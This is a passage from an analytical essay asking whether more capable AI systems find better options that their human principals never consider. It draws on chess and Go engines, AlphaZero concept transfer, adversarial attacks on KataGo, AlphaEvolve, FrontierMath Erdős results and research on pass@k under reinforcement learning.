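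A system may not be able to exploit combinations on this scale. If it has to check every combination, becoming a thousand times faster lets it add only about ten ingredients. 266 ideas have about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, studied AI as an aid to searching such spaces. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* summarises their view that any AI, however good, could not efficiently search all the combinations once the number of components grew large enough. Jones avoids the problem by assuming that people can discard bad combinations quickly and need time only for the promising ones. Without a shortcut like this, thin tails would slow progress.

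Jones also offers some evidence about whether real technology has a Pareto tail or a thin one. If ideas came from a Pareto distribution, each successful one would improve on the last by a fairly constant percentage, and a constant flow of new ideas would sustain steady growth. With a thin tail, the typical percentage improvement shrinks, so the flow has to increase to sustain steady growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which had seemed to support the Pareto view. But by 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, a little under half of them to American inventors. A separate measure of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

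This is moderately good evidence that valuable technical ideas are many and mostly small. It has weaknesses, which Jones largely acknowledges. Changes in the law altered what counts as a patent, and the number of breakthrough patents hardly changed between 1950 and 1980. The evidence also concerns improvements on the best technology a whole economy has found, while a town council usually starts well below that level. Even if each improvement is small, a principal who is many improvements behind can lose a great deal.

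### Experts, near-duplicates and bad ideas

The model treats the principal's ten options as random draws, which underestimates anyone who knows the subject. Jones quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Poincaré compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

Suppose an expert's ten options include the best of 1,000 random ones. If the system finds a million options, the expected number of unseen better ones falls from 90,900 to 998. The opportunity cost falls proportionally less. It drops by about half with normal values, from 3.32 to 1.62, and by only 3 per cent with Pareto values, from 1,767 to about 1,716. Expertise therefore leaves far fewer better options unseen, but if the tail is heavy, one much better than any the expert sees probably remains among them.

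Expertise is also narrower than this calculation assumes. People tend to think of what has worked before, as the experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest. A transport planner's ten options may therefore include the best of a thousand ways to rearrange routes and stops, but none that involves sharing vehicles with a hospital. The planner's expertise gives no advantage in finding unfamiliar plans of that kind.

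The assumption of independent draws is also a problem because many plans are nearly identical. Moving one bus by a minute creates a new timetable, and the system can repeat this for every bus on every line, so the number of unseen better options depends partly on how finely somebody describes them. Suppose a million plans fall into 1,000 families, each containing 1,000 plans of almost equal value, and the council's ten plans come from different families. There are still tens of thousands of better plans, but they belong to only about 90 families. If values are normally distributed, the best plan is worth about 3.24, as if the system had found only 1,000 plans, and the council loses about 1.70 instead of 3.32. Exact duplicates lengthen the list of better plans without adding to the principal's loss.

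Pruszczyk and Schehr describe a general version of this correction for draws that resemble their neighbours in a sequence but not draws much further away. It groups the draws into blocks, takes the best of each block and treats those winners as practically independent. Jones expects his results to hold under this kind of correlation. The block method doesn't work if the resemblance extends across the whole set, and *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) calls the classification of those cases an outstanding open problem. Options that share many ingredients could well be among them. Resemblance can also help a system, because once it has found one good plan it can search similar plans instead of drawing at random.

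Finally, the added options may be worse on average than the ones people already consider. When the economist Paul Romer presented his calculations of the number of possible combinations, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". The counting formula assumes that new options come from the same distribution as old ones. If they come from a worse one, far fewer of them may be good.

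If a principal's best option is worth 1.54, the average best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, about 62,000 of a million further draws would be better. The earlier figure of 90,900 is higher because it averages over principals, including those with unlucky draws. If the added options are worse by two standard deviations on average, only about 200 of the million are better. The best of them is worth about 2.86, so the principal loses 1.32 instead of 3.32. With only 1,000 added options of this kind, there would usually be no better one, and the premise that some of the additions are improvements would fail.

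However, unfamiliar options may be more varied as well as worse on average. If their average is two standard deviations lower but their spread is twice as wide, about 38,000 out of a million beat the principal's best. That is fewer than in the original case, but the best of them is worth about 7.7, which raises the principal's loss from 3.32 to about 6.2. For example, a plan for a town, a hospital and two schools to share vehicles would probably fail in most places, over insurance or over who gets the buses on Monday mornings, but where it works it can do more for the town than any rearrangement of the bus stops.

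## What chess and Go show about moves humans do not consider

Unfamiliar bus plans are hard to compare with familiar ones because nobody can run a thousand networks and see which works best. Board games make the comparison easier. Every game ends in a clear result, programs have played better than any human for years, and huge archives record what people chose in the same positions.

The standard example comes from March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid. *AlphaGo*, an account by the program's developer, Google DeepMind, explains that the program combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that selected moves and one that predicted the winner. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts, so it could estimate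 how likely a person was to play a given move.

AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with move 37 of the second game. It had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, but played it anyway and won. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still singled out move 37 as the play that demonstrated the potential of AI.

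The estimate is for how often people would play the move, not how often they would think of it. A professional might notice move 37 but reject it as too odd. A low probability also doesn't make a move good, since many terrible moves are just as unlikely. People can find good moves this unlikely too. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it helped him win his only game of the match.

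### How often people choose the engine's move

Researchers have compared very large numbers of ordinary moves to find out how often people and programs choose differently. Chess suits this well because players have an Elo rating, a number calculated from their results. Masters are rated 2200 or above, grandmasters typically above 2500, and world champions since 1972 have been around 2800.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the chess program Rybka 3 to analyse tournament games from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. For every other position, they recorded whether the player chose the program's top-rated move and, if not, how much worse the program rated the chosen move. The last column below divides the average error by the share of moves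 that differed from the program's top-rated move.

| Players' rating | Agreement with the engine's first choice | Average error per move, in pawns | Average error per disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.24 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.21 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.15 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.13 |

(The errors are scaled down in positions where one side is already ahead, because players there care less about small differences.)

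The players in the top and bottom rows are far apart in strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 would score about one point in 560 games against a player rated 2700. Yet the stronger player agrees with the engine only 13 percentage points more often. The loss per disagreement changes more, falling by nearly half. How often a player disagrees with the engine is therefore a poor measure of how much the player is losing.

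Human players disagree with chess engines partly because many positions contain several good moves. Regan and Haworth point out that if the five best moves are about equal, players should choose each of them roughly a fifth of the time. A player who never made a mistake would then disagree with the engine in about four out of five such positions.

Regan and Haworth also limited how far ahead the engine looked so that they could analyze more than 6,000 games on the hardware they had, and it played at a rating of only about 2650 to 2700 as a result. When a player rated 2700 disagreed with it, the player may well have been right. The comparison is more informative about players rated 1600, whom the engine clearly outclassed.

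Much stronger engines are not necessarily better at predicting what people will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess model built to play like a human of a chosen strength rather than to win. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes how Maia's developers trained a separate network for each rating range, on about 12 million online games apiece, and tested them on games they had not seen. For players rated 1100, Maia picked the human's move more than half the time, while Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, matched it about 35 per cent of the time. The difference shrank to about five percentage points at higher ratings, where people more often find the engine's move. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model for players of all strengths.

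A program can thus estimate which move people would play separately from which move is best, as AlphaGo did with move 37. But even Maia's predictions were wrong in a large share of positions, and it predicted only the moves players chose, not all the moves they considered.

### Extracting AlphaZero's ideas

People might miss a good move because they lack the time to calculate it or an idea that would make it attractive. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

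In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that AlphaZero developed in training. Schut and colleagues had to isolate whatever lay outside this overlap.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a direction in the network's activations, the long list of numbers that the network computes from a position. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it selects and others that it rejects. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the selected line and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

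v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

so that the concept is at least as strongly present all the way along the selected line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met the condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero and strips out irrelevant information. They searched only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas that separate two such strong versions are likely to be advanced ones.

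This produced many vectors, some of them meaningless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept, trained this "student" on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. If the concept was real and useful, the student should improve on the test positions by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For some of the remaining concepts, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved the student as much as 10,000 or more rounds of ordinary self-play.

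The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions spanned by each set of activations. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from each set of directions separately, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 per cent. Together the filters left about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

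The novelty test can show that an idea is missing from the moves grandmasters play, but not that they have never thought of it, since an idea they know and routinely reject would also be missing.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with no labels or verbal explanations. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

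The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. The first improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, the second from 4 to 7 out of 12, the third from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, since four people is a tiny sample and the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the lesson may have just prompted the players to look for strange moves. They had guarded against a similar problem with the AI student by training another on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random lines for comparison. Still, some of the best players in the world had, as a group, missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, and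 studying a dozen or so examples apparently helped.

One of the puzzles shows what they were missing. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the cover around Black's king. Four moves later in one line, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it is not.

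The grandmaster understood the point on seeing the line and called the bishop move "clever". Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both very old ideas in chess. The line was new because it combined them, and it did so for a slow positional advantage instead of an immediate attack. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's concepts often recombined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb, much as Weitzman's model of invention would predict.

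Some answers counted as failures even though the player had considered AlphaZero's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. One grandmaster considered the right move, a pawn advance, but misjudged it, rejecting it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero judged that the rook would be badly placed there and advanced the pawn anyway.

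### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger natural experiment began in early 2017, when a free Go engine built on the same kind of deep learning became available. *Computers and chess masters* reviews the work of Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points above where it started. Younger players gained the most.

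Shin and colleagues studied Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new engines. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did, which makes it less likely that some other change in 2017 caused the improvement.

In a further study, published in 2023, Shin and colleagues examined whether Go players were finding new moves or just making fewer mistakes with old ones. They found that novel decisions were associated with better ones after superhuman programs arrived. They suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition and explore, which may have improved their play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that openings also became more inventive between 2018 and 2021. Players probably borrowed some of their new moves from the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm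 cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games in which agreement with a program similar to AlphaGo's successor rose steeply from 2017.

A capable system can lead the people around it to consider more options, which slows the growth in better options they don't see. In Go, this did not close the gap between humans and programs. No human player has had a rating above 3,900 on the scale where AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, is rated 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Go players also had an unusually easy time learning from their programs, because they could give an engine any position and immediately see what it would play.

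### A visible board and an agreed goal

Chess and Go are in one way odd examples of options people cannot imagine, because every legal move is visible. The grandmaster could see that the bishop could go to g5, but he missed the plan that made the move worth playing, or its value.

Whether the better option was unseen therefore depends on whether an option means a single move or a plan several moves long. A beginner can list every legal move, but no one can list every plan. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁶ = 729 million ways to play the next three moves on each side. The bus council is worse off than the grandmaster because transport planning has no list of legal moves where the council might have come across pooled vehicles.

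The second and more important difference is that AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same objective, a win or failing that a draw, so there is no value error. If a grandmaster played whatever AlphaZero recommended, he would move the bishop to g5 and benefit from a plan he had failed to imagine. A principal loses nothing from unseen better options when the system picks the best of them on the principal's behalf. Chess supports the premise that such options exist, but a loss to the principal also requires a value error, which chess lacks.

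In chess, the closest thing to a value error comes from assumptions about the opponent. Schut and colleagues observe that people often make practical choices. In a drawn position, a person may choose a complicated move that is slightly inferior against perfect play but hard for another human to answer. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent plays as well as it does. If it advised a player who badly needed a win, it might recommend the most accurate way to draw instead of the complicated line the player would have preferred.

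### The rating of perfect play

Players can improve only until they play perfectly, so chess has a ceiling. Kenneth Regan estimates its height in his notes for a seminar, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Under the Elo formula, a player facing an opponent rated d points higher should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Now suppose that a player can score at least 25 per cent against any opponent whatsoever, for instance by drawing half the games and losing the rest. Setting E = 0.25 gives 10^(d/400) = 3, so d = 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191. No opponent, however brilliant, can be rated more than 191 points above that player.

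Regan thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this condition if they have plenty of time and vary their play a little. Without that variation, an opponent who could predict the engine's moves would steer the game towards its mistakes. He rounds the figure to 200 points and concludes that, if Stockfish 17 meets the condition, no player can be rated above the 3800s. He suggests 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The condition is the weak point of the argument, because it must hold against every possible opponent and engines have played only a few.

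A rating in that range would leave the best humans 700 to 1,200 points below the ceiling. Against a player at the ceiling, they would score about one point in 57 games if the gap were 700 points, and about one in 1,000 if it were 1,200. The best engines would have at most 191 points left to gain. An engine that searched a thousand times more widely would presumably find many moves it preferred to Stockfish's, but those moves could raise its score against Stockfish to at most 75 per cent.

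Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from data, by extending the trend in which higher-rated players agree more often with the engine. The trend line reaches 100 per cent agreement at a rating above 5,000, far outside his range. But major engines agree with one another on the best move only about 75 per cent of the time at the depths he used, so there is no reason to expect perfect play to match any one of them more often. The line reaches 75 per cent at a rating inside his range. Extending the trend in average error instead gives quite different estimates, including 3193 for a player who makes no errors. Regan warns against relying on any estimate above 3100 from these data alone, because the engine that judged the moves played at only about 3100 to 3200.

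Two engines can prefer different moves in a quarter of all positions and still score evenly against each other, so their many disagreements may matter little. If both sides play perfectly, each position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move can only keep that result or make it worse. Once a player has found a drawing move in a drawn position, no other move is strictly better, even if an engine ranks five others higher. Those moves are better only in that a fallible opponent is more likely to make a mistake after them.

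Many chess players believe that the starting position is a draw. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, gives this as the reason ratings should top out near 4,000, but he offers no calculation, and much of his article is a conversation with ChatGPT.

Even the best Go players seem to have been further from perfection. After AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version of the program, beat the world's top player Ke Jie 3–0, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." Although AlphaGo Master was far stronger than any human, it still missed a great deal. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 a few months later, a margin that corresponds to about 360 Elo points.

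### Blind spots of superhuman Go programs

A superhuman Go program can fall for a trap that an ordinary player could see coming. Greater playing strength therefore does not always fit the sampling model, in which the system finds every option its principal considers and others as well.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained it only against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies while searching for moves. It therefore learned to exploit patterns in KataGo's play instead of learning to play well. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

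The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained the attacker again. It then learned to lure KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues judged much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of games.

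The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, and another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness. The new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, all of which a human could easily handle correctly.

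KataGo's failure resembles the grandmaster's with the bishop. The move that would save the stones is legal and visible, but KataGo misjudges how urgent it is. A capability gap therefore varies across situations. KataGo is much stronger than people in most positions but weaker in a few, so it sometimes passes over moves that a weaker player would rightly choose.

A principal may therefore have some ideas that are better than anything its system proposes, even when the system is far more capable overall. The formula for unseen better options can also overstate their number, since it assumes the system has found and correctly judged every option in the considered set. The size of the overstatement is unclear, because the attackers needed a purpose-built program to find these positions, and a town council's problems are not selected to defeat its planning software.

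## Whether more capable AI systems search more widely outside games

A strong chess engine and a weak one choose from the same legal moves. Mathematics, programming and transport planning have no list of legal moves, so a more capable system might reach options that a weaker one never produces. It might instead only choose better among options that both produce, which would not support the premise that capability widens the option set.

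Mathematics and algorithm design are good places to test the premise, because a computer can often check whether a new answer beats the old one.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs and improves them by a process modelled on natural selection. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate answer. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones. The evaluator scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve uses the best to produce the next generation.

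In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the prominent mathematician Terence Tao, tried the system on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. Most of their programs searched for an answer instead of writing one down directly. Each search had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A single slow call to the language model could therefore start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

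One of the problems is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Mathematicians have proved that no arrangement can have more than 868 balls, so there may be much larger ones that nobody has found.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 problems and matched it in 36. It fell short in the other eight. So in about a third of the problems, there was at least one option better than anything mathematicians had published.

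That share depends on how the team picked the problems. Most of them could be expressed as maximizing or minimizing a number, which suits AlphaEvolve because it sometimes struggles without a smoothly varying score to optimize. This probably makes better options look more common than they are in mathematics generally. But the list also included solved problems, and for some of the others the existing record is probably the best possible. No system could have improved on those, so the share must be higher among problems where improvement was possible. The team reported every problem it tried, including those it tried only briefly.

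Most of the improvements seem to be options that people had overlooked. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when a result is already within reach of current mathematics but nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area could have found any one of the improvements in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two per problem, often in fields where the team had no special expertise.

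In a later project, AlphaEvolve helped five mathematicians find a structure they had not asked for. They wanted pairs of orderings of a deck of cards that made a certain measure of complexity as large as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote about fifty lines of code, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of two. When the mathematicians read those lines, they realised that the orderings lying between each pair formed a giant hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. One of them, Geordie Williamson, said the structure had been "in front of our nose" for fifty years.

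### What widens the search

People supplied a good deal of AlphaEvolve's range. One problem was to lower a constant whose best known value was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this until the team showed it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better when its user knew the subject.

Sometimes telling AlphaEvolve that a better answer existed was enough for it to find one. In one version of a problem about Nikodym sets, the aim is to leave out as many points as possible from a q × q grid while keeping a certain property. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out at most about q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways. A councillor who tells her planners she suspects there are plans nobody has thought of may be giving them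 useful information, even if she can't describe one.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate systems of this kind with much simpler ones. On mathematical bounds, the two performed about equally well when they searched the same space of possible answers, and enlarging the space improved both. The person who defines the space therefore strongly influences how widely a system searches. If the council asks for the best arrangement of routes and stops, even a system that searches a thousand times faster will not find the plan to pool vehicles, because that plan is outside the space.

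Starting from a good answer can also narrow a search. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-designed algorithms for computer systems, describes a task in which evolving a simple program produced a better result than evolving a stronger one. The stronger program restricted exploration, much as a familiar idea keeps chess players from seeing a better one.

The benefit of a more capable language model is less clear. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about fifteen times less per unit of text read and thirty times less per unit written. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On Nikodym sets, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions, though worse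 on average, were more varied.

A better system may also need fewer candidates. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

The number of candidates can also be a misleading measure of how widely a system searches, because a run that produces hundreds of programs may contain only a few distinct ideas. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four publicly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests. The most common change was adjusting numbers in an existing program. About 30 per cent of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of a run and automatically tuned their numbers,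 using just 24 trials each, and 13 of them then matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

### The FrontierMath Erdős problems

Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof and can't be turned into a score. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI systems on 68 conjectures of this kind. Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

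A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.

The difference of two against zero is unlikely to be luck, because it held up over repeated attempts. Astra solved the first of its two problems in all six attempts and the second in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts at these problems in total, and all eight failed. On these two problems at least, the newest model found answers that the others did not find for the same money. This is some of the clearest evidence for the premise that greater capability widens the set of options.

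Part of the difference may come from skill at writing Lean, since a model that found a proof but could not formalise it would score nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

Astra's range also depended on how much Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, spent. With more attempts and larger budgets, the model solved three more conjectures, bringing its total to five. In one of them, from 1931, Erdős considered sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. He conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly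 $20,000 for the official run. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

Some of the repeated solutions differed. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six solutions to one problem and three among the four solutions to the other. The two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same.

Apart from the odd conjecture that the standard axioms cannot settle, each of the 68 has a proof or a disproof, and finding it would be better than leaving the question open. The result of two in 68 therefore does not mean that better options are rare. It measures how many of these answers one system could find for $300. The problems had not become any easier since August, but by 29 October 17 of them had been solved, many in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*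 (2026).

Much of the difference between AlphaEvolve's one in three and Astra's one in 34 therefore comes from how the problems were chosen and what counted as success. Georgiev and colleagues chose problems that mostly suited AlphaEvolve, and they counted any improvement on a record. Bloom chose mostly problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and only a complete solution counted.

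Announcements from AI companies are even less reliable evidence. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes its ten results as "a selection". Adamczewski and Bloom call such results a numerator without a denominator. The ten could have come from twelve attempted problems or from a thousand, and the share of problems with a reachable better answer would differ greatly between the two cases.

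### Pass@k and the dispute over reinforcement learning

A language model usually gives a different answer each time it tries a problem, so what it can reach depends on how many tries it gets. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Pass@1 mostly measures how well a model chooses its answer, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring the size of its option set.

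Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before this training, called base models, with the trained versions. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

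The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

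Both can happen at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises its success on A to 90 per cent and lowers its success on B to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 11 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

With enough attempts, a model might hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in one test. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Increasing the randomness of the trained model's answers to match the base model's did not restore the lost range.

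Defenders of reinforcement learning, including the developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), reply that it can extend what a model can do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarises their argument that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time can find and reinforce solutions that are new to it. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

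Later work suggests that training enables a model to solve some new problems but makes it lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found changes in both directions when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total number of solved problems can fall even as the model solves new ones. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it.

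*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also presents the loss as reducible by developers. Most of its training method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could solve only occasionally.

In at least one case, the share of problems a model could solve within many attempts rose during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. On school mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned only to use its best reasoning first. That seems right for most of the problems, but it doesn't obviously explain the 2.4-point rise in pass@256.

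The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a model that chooses better at each step can complete solutions with more steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the obstacle to long solutions a multiplicative barrier. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, and has a 0.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, it completes the solution about once in 13 attempts. A solution that was practically out of reach is now in the model's option set, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

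Whether training widens the option set therefore depends partly on how many attempts count as practical. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would eventually contain the right answer, given an astronomical number of attempts. A principal who pays for each attempt cares about what the system can find in a few hundred or a few thousand.

These experiments mostly concern small models and one stage of training, reinforcement learning. Models also become more capable through distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation clearly widened the range of problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve. Astra and its predecessors differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so each generation could still solve a wider range of problems than the last, even if reinforcement learning narrows that range.

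### How varied the ideas are

Pass@k applies only to tasks with a correct answer. For open-ended requests, such as a metaphor or a bus plan, researchers measure how much a model's answers differ from one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers, even when different companies built them. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters. If that holds generally, a council that asked five systems for a bus plan might get much the same plan from each.

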